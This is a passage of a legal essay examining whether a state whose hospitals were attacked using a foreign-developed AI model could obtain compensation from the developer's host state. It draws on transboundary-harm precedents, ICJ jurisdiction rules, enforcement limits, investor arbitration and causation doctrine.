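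A claim over Chernobyl should have been easier than State B's because the Soviet state owned the reactor, so nobody had to argue about whether a government is responsible for a private company. The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system for an experiment and kept the reactor running, against Soviet safety rules, and the Soviet government acknowledged negligence. Malone considered the Soviet Union "certainly responsible" under international law but thought recovery uncertain and enforcement virtually impossible.

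Lawyers disagreed about what international law required of the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, published soon after the accident, Phillip Trimble of UCLA said that, apart from specific treaties, the law had not established that states are responsible for cross-border pollution. Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown replied that the *Corfu Channel* judgment at least required a timely warning. Xue's *Transboundary Damage in International Law* (2003) concludes that what states did after Chernobyl did not support strict liability, under which a state must pay for cross-border damage even without fault. That is a good reason to doubt that strict liability is a general rule, but it matters less for a claim based on due diligence, since the Soviet Union had admitted carelessness and had left its neighbours to discover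 the radiation themselves.

After the Chernobyl accident, Britain's agriculture minister said the government was considering a claim but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might use it as a precedent for claims against Britain over acid rain. Swedish officials studied whether they could sue Moscow and thought it unlikely that they could. The Soviet Union had never accepted the general jurisdiction of the ICJ. West Germany did demand money, because its own law obliged it to compensate its farmers, and the European Parliament called on Moscow to pay farmers in Western Europe. The state of Oregon announced that it would bill the Soviet Union $73,000 for radiation tests.

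An Italian farmer also sued the Soviet Union in an Italian court for $730. The immunity of foreign states usually bars such suits, as Nollkaemper (2010) explains in *Cluster-Litigation in Cases of Transboundary Environmental Harm*.

At the time of the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union had joined neither of the two main conventions on nuclear liability, and these would not have helped much. Doeker and Gehring, in *Private or International Liability for Transnational Environmental Damage*, show that Western governments designed the first largely to protect equipment suppliers from lawsuits, and that no one represented possible victims in the negotiations. The later convention, open to all countries, allowed a state to limit a plant operator's liability to $5 million per accident. Thirty years after Chernobyl, Suttenberg (2016) found that the rules were clear for accidents with purely domestic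 effects but still much less clear for serious cross-border ones.

The Cosmos 954 case is about as close a historical comparison to Chernobyl as there is. In both, the Soviet Union caused radioactive contamination and gave poor warning, and the victims couldn't force it into court. But Canada had a treaty that settled the question of fault in advance and provided a procedure for claims. Canada was also a single claimant that could be satisfied with C$3 million, whereas paying one victim of Chernobyl would have invited claims from most of the continent. We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered more. A treaty like the one Canada used might make a government pay for a small AI incident but not for a catastrophe.

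### The Rhine

Of the private companies involved in these disasters, only Sandoz, a Swiss chemical company, paid victims abroad on a large scale. On 1 November 1986 a fire destroyed its warehouse at Schweizerhalle, near Basel, which held about 1,250 tonnes of pesticides and other chemicals. Firefighters used 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres of water, and most of it ran into the Rhine, carrying red dye, insecticides and mercury compounds. The poison killed eels for about 400 kilometres downstream, and waterworks along the river had to stop operating for more than 18 days (Giger 2009, *The Rhine red, the fish dead*).

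France, West Germany and the Netherlands could have argued that Switzerland had supervised the company badly. The warehouse had been built for machinery and had no adequate smoke detectors or sprinklers. Giger writes that Switzerland's 1991 ordinance on major accidents filled a gap in its rules on storing chemicals. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, writes that Switzerland and Germany were not exchanging information, even though the fire was right at their border. This lack of communication would have supported a claim that Switzerland warned its neighbours too late.

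The governments discussed the fire with each other as a problem of river management. According to a chronology by ICPR, the international commission for protecting the Rhine, their ministers met within two weeks, and the day after the meeting Sandoz admitted that it had underestimated the risk of the storage. Sandoz then paid around 43 million Swiss francs in damages across Switzerland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, plus 10 million for research on the river's ecosystem, according to Susanne Schanda, writing for swissinfo 20 years later. Jung (2025), in *Transboundary Water Pollution in Private International Law*, treats the fire as a leading example of cross-border civil liability, meaning claims by victims against the polluter itself.

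Sandoz's payment explains much of why no state made a claim, but perhaps not all of it. France and West Germany were also upstream of the Netherlands and had their own chemical and mining industries on the river. Like Britain with its acid rain, they had reason to avoid a precedent that a government must pay for what its country's factories spill, and the payment may have helped them avoid it.

Doeker and Gehring think governments would generally rather make the industry pay than admit a breach, because admitting one may mean having to stop an activity that the economy depends on. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in 1967 and fouled the English Channel, existing maritime law gave Britain a claim worth $48. Britain pressed for a new treaty regime, and the resulting agreements put the cost on shipowners and a fund financed by the oil industry. The negotiators never seriously discussed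 making the ship's flag state pay, and governments would not even guarantee their oil companies' contributions to the fund.

This arrangement depends on the company having money. In January 2000, at least 100,000 cubic metres of cyanide-contaminated water escaped from a gold mine at Baia Mare in Romania and killed almost all life in long stretches of the Tisza, mostly in Hungary. An Australian company and a Romanian state company jointly owned the mine. *The Tisza Cyanide Disaster and International Law* (Schwabach 2000) reports that the Australian owner went into voluntary receivership, and that Hungary and Yugoslavia announced they would seek compensation.

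Hungary had a strong legal case against Romania by the standards of this field. Schwabach finds that Romania had breached two river treaties it shared with Hungary, one of which required arbitration of disputes that remained unresolved after 12 months. There was still no interstate award. Governments instead negotiated a protocol, concluded in 2003, that would make industrial plant operators liable for such accidents. Jung notes that it has never entered into force.

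An AI developer could resemble either company. If it can pay for the harm, State B may never need to establish what State A owed. If the loss is $50 billion and the developer goes bankrupt, State B will be closer to Hungary's position, except that it will have no arbitration clause.

### Smoke over Malaysia and Singapore

Unlike the other disasters, the fires in Indonesia keep happening. Companies and small farmers burn forest and drained peatland to clear it, often illegally, and in dry years the smoke covers Singapore and much of Malaysia for weeks. Researchers at Harvard and Columbia estimated that the smoke of 2015 caused about 100,000 early deaths, over 90 per cent of them in Indonesia.

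In principle, a due diligence claim against Indonesia over the haze would be stronger than most. Indonesia can't say it didn't know about the fires, and it often failed to enforce its laws against burning. The South China Sea tribunal later faulted China for the same kind of failure. Proof would be harder, since a claimant would have to trace smoke to particular fires that officials could have prevented. The countries of the region signed a treaty on haze in 2002, but Indonesia ratified it only in 2014, and the treaty provides for settling disputes by consultation or negotiation, not in court.

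Indonesia has apologised to Malaysia and Singapore for the smoke from its fires, including through President Yudhoyono in 2013, but has not compensated them. The apologies were political courtesies that did not admit a breach. In 2015 Indonesia's vice-president complained that the neighbours never thanked Indonesia for the eleven months of the year when the air was clean. Singapore also targeted companies instead of the state, passing a law in 2014 that lets it fine them for fires abroad that pollute its air.

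These governments have taken other disputes to the ICJ. Indonesia and Malaysia asked it to decide who owned two small islands, and Malaysia and Singapore did the same over another. In those cases both sides wanted an answer and either might win, whereas Indonesia could only lose by consenting to a case about haze. Its neighbours also had some reason not to press it, because Malaysian and Singaporean investors own some of the plantations, and because members of the regional bloc, ASEAN, prefer not to interfere in each other's affairs.

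### COVID-19

The pandemic did far more damage than the other disasters, and a claim over it would be the hardest to assess. Miller, in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (2023), cites more than 600 million confirmed cases, perhaps 20 million deaths and many trillions of dollars in losses. He argues that the no-harm principle extends beyond pollution, so China would be responsible if regulatory failures there caused the pandemic. He does not try to establish that they did. Other lawyers he cites, among them Chimène Keitner and Sophie Capicchiano Young, question whether China is liable and whether seeking redress is practical.

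A claim that China warned other states too late would not depend on where the virus came from. The World Health Organization's regulations require states to report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But the claimant would have to show how many deaths an earlier report would have prevented, and its own response would come under scrutiny. Miller would reduce what China owed to reflect the harmed states' contribution to their losses, so a government that had responded badly would have had less reason to bring a claim. He also points out that these rules apply to every state, including the United States. A government that sued China would be accepting that it could be held to the same standard if the next outbreak began on its own territory.

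President Trump said in April 2020 that his government might seek substantial damages from China over the COVID-19 pandemic, but no country went on to bring a claim against China. Missouri sued China in an American court, which in 2025 ordered China to pay about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment. China did not take part in the case, and a lawsuit by an American state is not a claim by one country against another.

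Australia's experience suggests how China might have retaliated against a state that made a claim. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the pandemic, a much milder step than demanding money. Within weeks China imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing, and it later imposed duties on Australian wine. Australia challenged both measures at the World Trade Organization, where China could not refuse jurisdiction. The Australian government was therefore willing to litigate against China during the dispute when it had a forum and a familiar kind of case.

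### Which explanations hold up

States might have made no claim over COVID-19 because their legal case was weak, as nobody has established the facts. That does not explain why no state made a claim over Chernobyl, where the Soviet Union admitted negligence, and it is a poor explanation for Baia Mare.

The lack of a court is a better explanation, because it applies to Chernobyl, the haze and, for most purposes, COVID-19. But Canada got its C$3 million even though no court could bind the Soviet Union, and Hungary got no award against Romania despite an arbitration clause. Access to a court or tribunal probably makes payment more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

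The British minister's remark about acid rain is the best single piece of evidence that states fear setting a precedent. That fear should be strongest among states that engage in the same dangerous activity. Governments with large AI developers of their own will therefore be reluctant to bring the first claim, though they may also have the most capable lawyers and the most leverage. A country with no AI industry has less to fear from a precedent, but it may depend on the host state for trade or for access to the models. Fear of diplomatic consequences is harder to document because officials seldom admit to fearing a trading partner, and the barley duties are suggestive at best.

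The reply that states settle strong claims quietly fits Cosmos 954 well. It fits the Rhine only partly, because the victims' money came from Sandoz, so the settlement is evidence about the company's liability and almost no evidence about Switzerland's. The reply fails for Chernobyl and the haze. The harmed states had serious claims and received no compensation, and a payment on the scale of their losses would have been very hard to hide from parliaments and farmers. We can't tell whether the reply fits COVID-19, because an unpaid claim is evidence of a weak rule only if the claim was good.

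## Why most claims cannot reach a court, and what happens where they can

International courts can decide only disputes between states that have consented, so State B could have an excellent claim but no court to hear it. ELAC (2023), an Oxford research institute, calls this a major difference from national law, under which a court can order a defendant to appear without the defendant's consent.

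*Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) lists four ways states can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction. Two states can agree to send it a particular dispute, or one can file a case and the other then accept it. States can also consent before any dispute exists, through a treaty clause or a general declaration.

### Consent after the attack

State B could ask State A to sign a special agreement, a treaty that sends one existing dispute to the Court. State A, like Indonesia over the haze, would have little reason to sign because it could only lose. Canada accepted arbitration in Trail Smelter and Britain accepted it in Alabama, but mainly to end the disputes.

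State B could also file its case and invite State A to accept the Court's jurisdiction. This occasionally works, as when France accepted cases brought by the Republic of Congo and Djibouti. In 2014 the Marshall Islands invited six nuclear powers that had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction to defend their record on disarmament, but none agreed.

### General declarations

Article 36(2) of the ICJ Statute allows a state to declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made a similar declaration. Penny counts 74 such declarations, from fewer than 40 per cent of UN members. Fifty-eight of the declarations contain at least one substantive reservation, which excludes some kinds of dispute or some opponents. About one in three ICJ cases were brought under such declarations.

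Ten countries with AI developers of their own have taken these positions:

| State | General declaration | Limits that matter most for an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None since 1986 | – |
| China | None | – |
| United Kingdom | Yes (2017) | Six months' notice of any claim; no claims by Commonwealth members; Britain can change its reservations at once |
| France | None since 1974 | – |
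| Japan | Yes (2015) | No surprise suits by states that have only just accepted jurisdiction |
| South Korea | None | – |
| Canada | Yes (2023) | Six months' notice; no claims by Commonwealth members; Canada can amend or withdraw at once |
| India | Yes (2019) | No disputes about national security measures; no claims by Commonwealth members; India can amend or withdraw at once |
| Israel | None since 1985 | – |
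| United Arab Emirates | None | – |

The ICJ's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) lists 73 states, and Iran has since made a declaration too. France, Israel, South Korea and the Emirates are not on the list. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration, so if State A is the United States or China, State B cannot use this route.

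Suppose State A is Britain, and State B has its own declaration and is outside the Commonwealth. The ICJ's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) requires State B to notify Britain in writing of the claim and of its intention to go to court, and then wait six months before filing. During those months, Britain could add a reservation excluding disputes about AI, which would take effect as soon as it notified the UN. State B could then no longer bring its case. A reservation made after State B had filed would not stop the case.

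Penny describes the notice rule in Canada's declaration as copied almost word for word from Britain's, and concludes that Canada's acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction is compulsory "in name only". A Canadian official told a Senate committee in 2024 that the rule encourages states to talk before they litigate. Penny responds that talks lose much of their urgency when one side can stop the court from hearing the case. Blocking a particular case would embarrass Canada, and another state might challenge the move as an abuse, but Penny thinks it would take a "courageous Court" to hear the case anyway.

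India would have more ways to avoid State B's claim. Its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction (ICJ, 2019) excludes disputes connected with armed conflict and similar situations, including measures India takes to protect its national security. A government that treats its AI companies as a strategic asset could argue that this exclusion covers its decisions about them. India also excludes most disputes about multilateral treaties unless every party to the treaty joins the case.

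Japan is the most exposed of the ten to a suit. The main subject its declaration excludes is living resources of the sea, which would not cover a claim about software. State B would need to have made its own declaration well before suing, since Japan rejects suits by states that accept jurisdiction only to bring them.

Japan added the exclusion for marine life in October 2015, the year after it lost a case to Australia over whaling. The ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) explains that the exclusion prevents another suit of that kind. Britain narrowed its declaration in 2017, after the Marshall Islands had sued it over nuclear disarmament. Duncan, a foreign minister, mentioned that case when he announced the change to Parliament (*International Court of Justice*, 2017). Canada narrowed its declaration in 2023, two months after Iran sued it.

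Canada has also excluded disputes before anyone sued. In 1970 it passed laws to control pollution in Arctic waters and at the same time barred claims about them. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said that Canada would not litigate "vital issues where the law is either inadequate or non-existent". A government with a large AI industry could give the same reason today. In 1994 Canada excluded disputes over certain fisheries two days before it introduced a controversial law on them. When Spain sued over a seized trawler, the Court applied this reservation and dismissed the case, though the judges remarked that states sometimes make reservations because they feel vulnerable about the legality of what they are doing.

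The United States tried something similar in April 1984, announcing three days before Nicaragua sued that it no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about Central America. This failed because its declaration had promised six months' notice of any change. Many states still make that promise, so State B's claim would be much safer against one of them. However, the United States withdrew its declaration altogether after the Court accepted Nicaragua's case.

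### Treaty clauses

Treaties are the more common way of bringing an unwilling state to the Court. State B would need a treaty that binds both states, imposes a duty relevant to the release of the model, and contains a compromissory clause that State A has not opted out of.

Sudan had a treaty with such a clause, but it lost because the United Arab Emirates had opted out of the clause. In March 2025 Sudan sued the Emirates under the Genocide Convention, accusing it of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, in attacks on the Masalit people of West Darfur. Sudan asked the court for provisional measures requiring the Emirates to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, so the case was partly about a duty to restrain others. Article IX of the convention sends disputes to the ICJ, but the Emirates had made a reservation to that article when it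 joined in 2005, and no state, including Sudan, had objected.

Sudan argued that the reservation was too vague to keep the Court out, and that if it did keep the Court out, it defeated the purpose of the convention. In *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), the ICJ rejected both arguments. The judges read the reservation as excluding every dispute under Article IX, and held that it affected only how disputes are settled, not the duties about genocide. They refused the measures by fourteen votes to two and struck out the whole case by nine votes to seven, two months after Sudan filed it. They did not consider whether the accusations were true, but added that the Emirates had to obey the convention whether or not a court could hear a case about it.

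Only 16 states have made reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Manifest Lack of Justice?*. The United States is one of them, and the Court applied its reservation in Yugoslavia's 1999 case against it. Most states that take on a duty as basic as preventing genocide therefore also accept a court's jurisdiction over it, but the exceptions include the country with the most AI developers.

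State B would have trouble finding a suitable AI treaty. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, described most international efforts to govern AI as non-binding, and thought a binding regime unlikely in the near term because the United States and China are reluctant to accept limits on their sovereignty. The main binding text is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so it gives no court compulsory jurisdiction, even between two states for which it is in force. It also leaves each party considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies. No other AI treaty appears to fill the gap.

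Two related regimes are more useful. The UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, lets states take disputes to arbitration and then to the ICJ, although parties may opt out of this. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. It covers criminalising cybercrime and helping other states investigate it, so State B could use it if State A refused to pursue the attackers, much as Ukraine used the treaty on terrorism financing against Russia. State B probably could not use it to complain that State A let a company release a model.

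If both states belonged to the European Union, State B could take State A to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to carry out its duties under the EU's AI Act. The court has compulsory jurisdiction over all member states, but governments almost never use this procedure against each other, and any financial penalty goes to the EU rather than the injured state.

### Germany's objections to Nicaragua's case

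A state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction can still dispute for years whether a particular case falls within it. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024, alleging among other things that Germany had failed to prevent genocide in Gaza and had given Israel weapons and other support. Germany has accepted the Court's jurisdiction through both a general declaration and Article IX of the Genocide Convention.

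The Court refused provisional measures in April 2024 by fifteen votes to one. According to *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Law for Palestine, the Court relied on Germany's account of its arms export licensing system and of a fall in the value of the licences it was granting. A host state with a licensing system for AI models might be able to use it in the same way to oppose provisional measures.

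In October 2025 Germany filed preliminary objections, which suspended the main case. It filed on the last permitted day (Talmon 2025, *Nicaragua v. Germany*). The hearings on the objections ended on 10 September 2026 (McIntyre 2026, *Schrödinger's Breach*), and the Court does not appear to have ruled since. Law for Palestine presumed a ruling before February 2027, while Talmon expected one in the first half of 2027 and, if the case survives, a final judgment around 2030.

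State A could reuse several of Germany's objections. Germany says no legal dispute existed between the two countries when Nicaragua filed its case. The Marshall Islands had lost on the same argument, and State B could guard against it by first sending State A a detailed complaint. But if State A's declaration resembles Britain's, the complaint would also give State A time to change the declaration. Germany also relies on the date limit in its own declaration, which covers only situations and facts after 2008.

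The objection that could most damage State B's case rests on the *Monetary Gold* principle, named after a 1954 case. Under this principle, the ICJ will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of an absent state. Germany has raised this objection to Nicaragua's claim, arguing that the Court cannot judge German support for Israel without judging Israel. If the hackers who attacked State B's hospitals worked for a third government, State A would make the same argument about that government. State B would then have to argue that its case is only about what State A's officials neglected to do. Nicaragua has taken that approach, so the ruling on Germany's objections should help show whether it works.

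### Advisory opinions

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and the Security Council and some UN agencies can ask too. An opinion does not bind anyone, so the Court doesn't need any state's consent to give one. The Assembly votes on whether to ask, and no country can veto the request.

The Court may decline to answer, and governments regularly urge it to decline when a request concerns a dispute between particular states. After the Assembly asked in December 2022 about Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territory, the Government of Canada (2023) argued that the Court should refuse, partly because an interested state had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction over the underlying dispute. The Court answered anyway in July 2024.

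Mauritius used an advisory opinion to get around a reservation. It claimed the Chagos Islands from Britain but could not sue, because Britain's reservation excluded disputes with Commonwealth members. Mauritius instead persuaded the General Assembly to ask the Court for an opinion, and in 2019 the Court advised that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Britain dismissed the opinion as non-binding and ignored the Assembly's six-month deadline, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands over. The opinion was one of several pressures on Britain, but Mauritius would probably have got much less without it.

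State B could ask the Assembly to request an opinion on what states must do to supervise AI developers. The Court gave an opinion on climate change in 2025 after such a request. An opinion on AI could settle whether the general duty of care covers AI, and State A would find it awkward to reject the answer. But the Court could not award State B its $50 billion in an opinion, and it would be unlikely to examine what State A's officials knew and did about one model. State B would also need more countries to vote for the request than against it, and many of them might depend on State A for their AI systems.

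### Enforcement through the Security Council

Even if State B won a judgment, State A might refuse to pay. Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges members to comply with the ICJ's judgments in their own cases. If State A did not comply, State B could ask the Security Council to recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment, but any of the five permanent members could veto them. The Charter requires Council members to abstain from some votes on disputes to which they are parties, but not from votes on enforcing a judgment, so a permanent member could veto enforcement against itself.

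In 1986, the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and that it owed Nicaragua reparation. That October, eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution calling for full compliance with the ruling and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

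The Council has never ordered measures under Article 94 to enforce a judgment. The two leading AI powers both hold vetoes, so State B could expect no enforcement if State A were either of them, and possibly none if State A were a close ally of one. A judgment would still be worth having, because losing states sometimes pay without being forced, as Uganda began to do in 2022.

### Mexico's consent to hear claims in bulk

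Governments have sometimes agreed to let a tribunal hear large numbers of claims on behalf of injured people. Mexico and the United States did so in a convention signed in September 1923, days after the United States recognised Mexico's government. Each state could present its citizens' claims against the other that had arisen since 1868. Together they filed more than 3,000 claims.

One of these was for the family of Byron Janes, the American superintendent of a mine at El Tigre in Sonora. In July 1918 a dismissed employee shot him dead in front of many witnesses. The police chief heard within minutes, but he took time to gather his men and then insisted that they have mounts. They set out more than an hour after the shooting, and by then the killer had left. He stayed for a week at a ranch about six miles away, but the authorities didn't catch him.

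In 1925 the commission held that Mexico had failed in its duty to pursue and punish the killer. It found Mexico liable for its own negligence but refused to treat it as an accomplice to the murder. It valued the harm from that negligence separately from the harm of the murder, basing damages on the grief and indignity the family suffered because the killer went free. It awarded $12,000 of the $25,000 the United States had claimed. Separating the two harms made causation much easier to prove, because the family didn't have to show that better policing would have saved Janes.

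The commission awarded compensation over several other killings in which the authorities had let the culprits escape. It also rejected claims, including one for $100,000 from the widow and daughter of Paul Neer, another mine superintendent, whom armed men had killed in 1924. The commission thought the Mexican authorities might have acted more vigorously, but it did not find their efforts so poor that any reasonable person would recognise them as inadequate. The two rulings suggest that the standard of care was hard for claimants to meet, but not impossible.

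Payment was slow even though Mexico had consented in advance. The commission had decided only a small share of its claims when it stopped hearing cases in 1931. Ten years later, Mexico agreed to pay $40 million to settle these and other American claims.

### Foreign investors

Investors today have better access to a tribunal than either the Janes family or State B. In more than 2,000 treaties, governments promise to treat each other's investors properly, and most of these treaties let investors take the host state to arbitration without asking their own government. Many include a promise of "full protection and security", which tribunals usually read as a duty to take reasonable care to protect the investment from violence, including by private people.

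The first award under such a treaty was *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* in 1990. Asian Agricultural Products, a Hong Kong company, owned part of a shrimp farm in an area where Tamil rebels were active. In January 1987 government forces moved against rebels they believed were using the farm. More than 20 employees died and the farm was destroyed. The evidence did not show which side had done the damage.

The company argued that Sri Lanka had guaranteed the farm's safety and was liable whatever had happened. The tribunal rejected this and asked whether the government had shown due diligence. It found that the government could have asked the farm's managers to remove suspected staff before resorting to an armed operation. Because the government had not tried such precautions, Sri Lanka was liable even though nobody could prove who had destroyed the farm. The company had claimed about $8 million and received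 $460,000 plus interest.

Awards have grown since then. In 2018 a tribunal ordered Libya to pay about $50 million to Cengiz, a Turkish construction company, for failing to protect the company's work camps during the violence of 2011.

According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, investors win compensation in a little over a quarter of concluded cases, states win more than a third, and roughly a fifth are settled. These figures cover every kind of investment claim, and most claims concern governments' own actions, such as cancelling a licence or seizing property. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often investors succeed when they claim that a state failed to protect them adequately.

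### Whether access explains the rarity

These tribunals applied much the same standard of care State B would have to rely on. The US–Mexico commission alone held a state responsible for neglect in dealing with private violence several times within a few years, whereas interstate claims produced only ten rulings in about a century and a half. If the standard were close to impossible to meet, claimants with access to a court should have failed too. Lack of access therefore seems to be the main reason rulings are rare. This doesn't mean claimants would usually win if they had a court, since tribunals rejected many claims like the Neers' and in others awarded much less than claimants asked for.

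An investor's access to a tribunal depends on the host state's consent and on the investor's freedom to decide for itself whether to sue. It can do so without worrying, as Britain did over acid rain, that its own government will one day face the same claim. Hungary had an arbitration clause against Romania and still obtained no award after the cyanide spill, so State B might not use a court available to it if its government had reasons to keep quiet. Letting State B's hospitals and patients bring claims themselves would remove that obstacle.

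Human rights courts hear such claims, but mostly from people inside the state they accuse. In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had failed to protect the lives of people near Naples, where criminal groups and others had dumped and burned toxic waste for decades. In 2024 the same court refused to hear a climate change case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because the young people were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The court would probably refuse to hear patients in State B for the same reason, and neither the United States nor China has accepted its authority.

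How foreign investors have fared is a poor guide to how AI victims would fare, even if the victims had a court. The shrimp farm was in Sri Lanka, and Janes died within reach of the Mexican police. In both cases the tribunal could reconstruct what officials had known and compare it with what they did over a few hours or days. State B's victims, by contrast, would have to show what State A should have done about a model that strangers later used to attack a hospital in another country.

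States also consented in these cases for reasons that State A lacks. Host states accept arbitration because they want foreign capital, and Mexico accepted it because it wanted normal relations with the United States. State A would gain nothing comparable by consenting to claims from patients in State B. An investment treaty covers an investor's property in the host state, so a company from State B might have a claim if its data centre in State A were attacked, but hospitals in State B would not.

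Even with those incentives, governments sometimes withdraw consent when claims become expensive. India ended most of its investment treaties after losing a case in 2011 and facing a series of others, much as Japan and Britain rewrote their declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction. States have accepted these tribunals when they thought they could afford the risk. A government that hosts a leading AI developer would be exposing itself to claims of unknown size, with $50 billion perhaps at the low end. It would probably want a cap on compensation or a narrow list of permitted claims before accepting any court's jurisdiction.

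## The difficulty of proof, causation and delay

Even if a court could hear the case, State B would have to prove that State A's neglect caused its losses. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had to prove something similar against Uganda. It filed its case at the ICJ in June 1999. The court found Uganda responsible in December 2005 but did not set the amount of compensation until February 2022.

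Ugandan troops had entered eastern Congo with the Congolese government's permission, to fight rebels hostile to Uganda. The Congo withdrew its permission by August 1998, but the troops stayed until June 2003. They occupied the district of Ituri, backed rebel movements elsewhere and fought the Rwandan army in the city of Kisangani. Much of the case was about the actions of Uganda's own soldiers, but the part relevant to State B is about armed groups that Uganda did not control.

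### Two rules on armed groups

The ICJ's 2022 compensation judgment in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* applied a different rule to Ituri than to the rest of the country.

Uganda was occupying Ituri, so it had a "duty of vigilance" to prevent abuses by anyone in the district, including rebels acting on their own account. The Court had found in 2005 that Uganda failed in this duty. It now held that Uganda owed reparation for any injury there unless Uganda could show that its failure had not caused that injury. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*, the lawyer Ori Pomson adds that the Congo first had to produce some evidence of the injury.

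Uganda objected that two communities in Ituri, the Hema and the Lendu, had been in conflict for more than a century before its army arrived. It also cited Bosnia v. Serbia, where the Court had denied Bosnia compensation because of doubts about causation. The Court replied that the earlier ruling concerned only the Genocide Convention and that the Congo's case, unlike Bosnia's, involved an occupation.

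Outside Ituri, the Congo still bore the burden of proof. Uganda did not control the rebels there and had not breached any duty of vigilance over them, so it owed nothing for their acts as such. But Uganda had unlawfully trained and supported one movement, and the Court said it would examine, for each kind of damage, whether that support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause. Pomson notes that the judges gave little indication of how they did this, except for the recruitment of child soldiers.

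If rebels burned one village inside Ituri and another outside it, Uganda had to prove that proper policing would not have saved the first, and the Congo had to prove that Ugandan support led to the burning of the second. Twenty years later, neither side could prove much about any single village, so whichever side had the burden of proof was likely to lose.

### Whether a regulator resembles an occupier

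State B would like the Ituri rule to apply to its own claim. State A would then have to prove that testing or delaying the model would have made no difference.

The Court explained the shift only briefly, saying that the occupation had a "direct bearing" on proof and causation. One plausible reason is that an occupier takes over from the authorities that would otherwise keep order, so nobody else is in a position to prevent the harm. Another is that an occupier is better placed than the victims to know what happened. The Congo argued that Uganda had itself created the situation in which evidence disappeared. The Court has also been flexible about the burden of proof in other cases where the respondent could establish the facts more easily.

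The argument about access to evidence applies fairly well to AI, because State A can demand a developer's test results and State B can't. In one respect State A might even have more control than Uganda had, since one company with a known address is easier to supervise than militias scattered across a district.

The argument about displaced authorities does not apply here because State B still governs its own territory. It can set security standards for its hospitals, disconnect them from the internet and investigate the attack. The developer's legal rights also limit State A's power over it, whereas an occupying army controls the district by force.

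State B also faces a contrary precedent in *Corfu Channel*, where the ICJ held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. Every host state has that kind of control, so extending the Ituri rule to AI regulators would come close to reversing the holding. The Court did allow a victim without access to the evidence to rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, and State B could probably claim the same allowance. State B might have a stronger case for the Ituri rule against a government that had put its own officials inside the laboratory with the power to veto releases, but it might then be able to attribute the release to the state directly and would have less need of the rule.

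### The causal test for a failure to act

Under the general test, a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its loss. The Congo sought compensation for everything connected to Uganda's conduct by an uninterrupted chain of events, but the ICJ held that such a chain was not enough. The Court also said that the link required may vary with the rule a state has broken and with the nature and extent of the injury, so claimants have some room to argue over what they must show.

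Causation is harder to prove when the wrong is a failure to act. A court can look at what happened when a soldier shot someone, but when a regulator does nothing, the court has to work out what would have happened if the regulator had acted, which nobody can observe.

State B would first have to say which measure State A should have taken, such as a three-month delay for more testing. It would then have to show that the tests would have found the dangerous ability, that the developer would have fixed it, that the fix would have held against determined attackers, and that the attackers had no adequate substitute. If each of these four steps was 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the probability that the delay would have prevented the attack is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. State B could therefore show that every step was likely and still fail to show that the delay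 would probably have prevented the attack.

The last step may be the weakest. Competing developers often release models of similar ability within months of each other, so State A could argue that the attackers would have used another model. A delay might also only have postponed the attack. State B would then have to prove that its hospitals would have used the extra time to fix their systems, which is difficult if they were slow to fix them before.

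Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, separates this factual question from the legal question of whether the harm was direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding a state responsible. He argues that known methods of manipulating AI systems are foreseeable, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented ones might break the causal chain. He is writing about AI that states themselves use in cyber operations, but extending his argument to a private developer seems reasonable where the government had been warned of exactly this misuse. State A could then hardly describe the attackers as an unforeseeable intervention. But foreseeability doesn't help with the factual question, because a government may foresee an attack and still have been unable to stop it.

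State B might do better to argue that State A failed to warn it. That claim succeeded in *Corfu Channel*, where the counterfactual was simple because a crew that knows about a minefield stays out of it. If State A had told State B what the model could do, the hospitals could have disconnected vulnerable systems or prepared to run without them. State B would still have to show that the hospitals would have acted on the warning, but it could use its own institutions' records to do so. But a warning would have prevented only part of the damage.

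#### When several parties contributed

The Congo accepted that Uganda was not to blame for the whole war, and proposed that Uganda pay for 45 per cent of the damage, roughly matching the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The ICJ said this figure had no basis in law or fact. It also held that Uganda did not escape responsibility just because other states and rebels had contributed to the harm. One contributor may have to pay for all the damage or only a share, depending on the circumstances.

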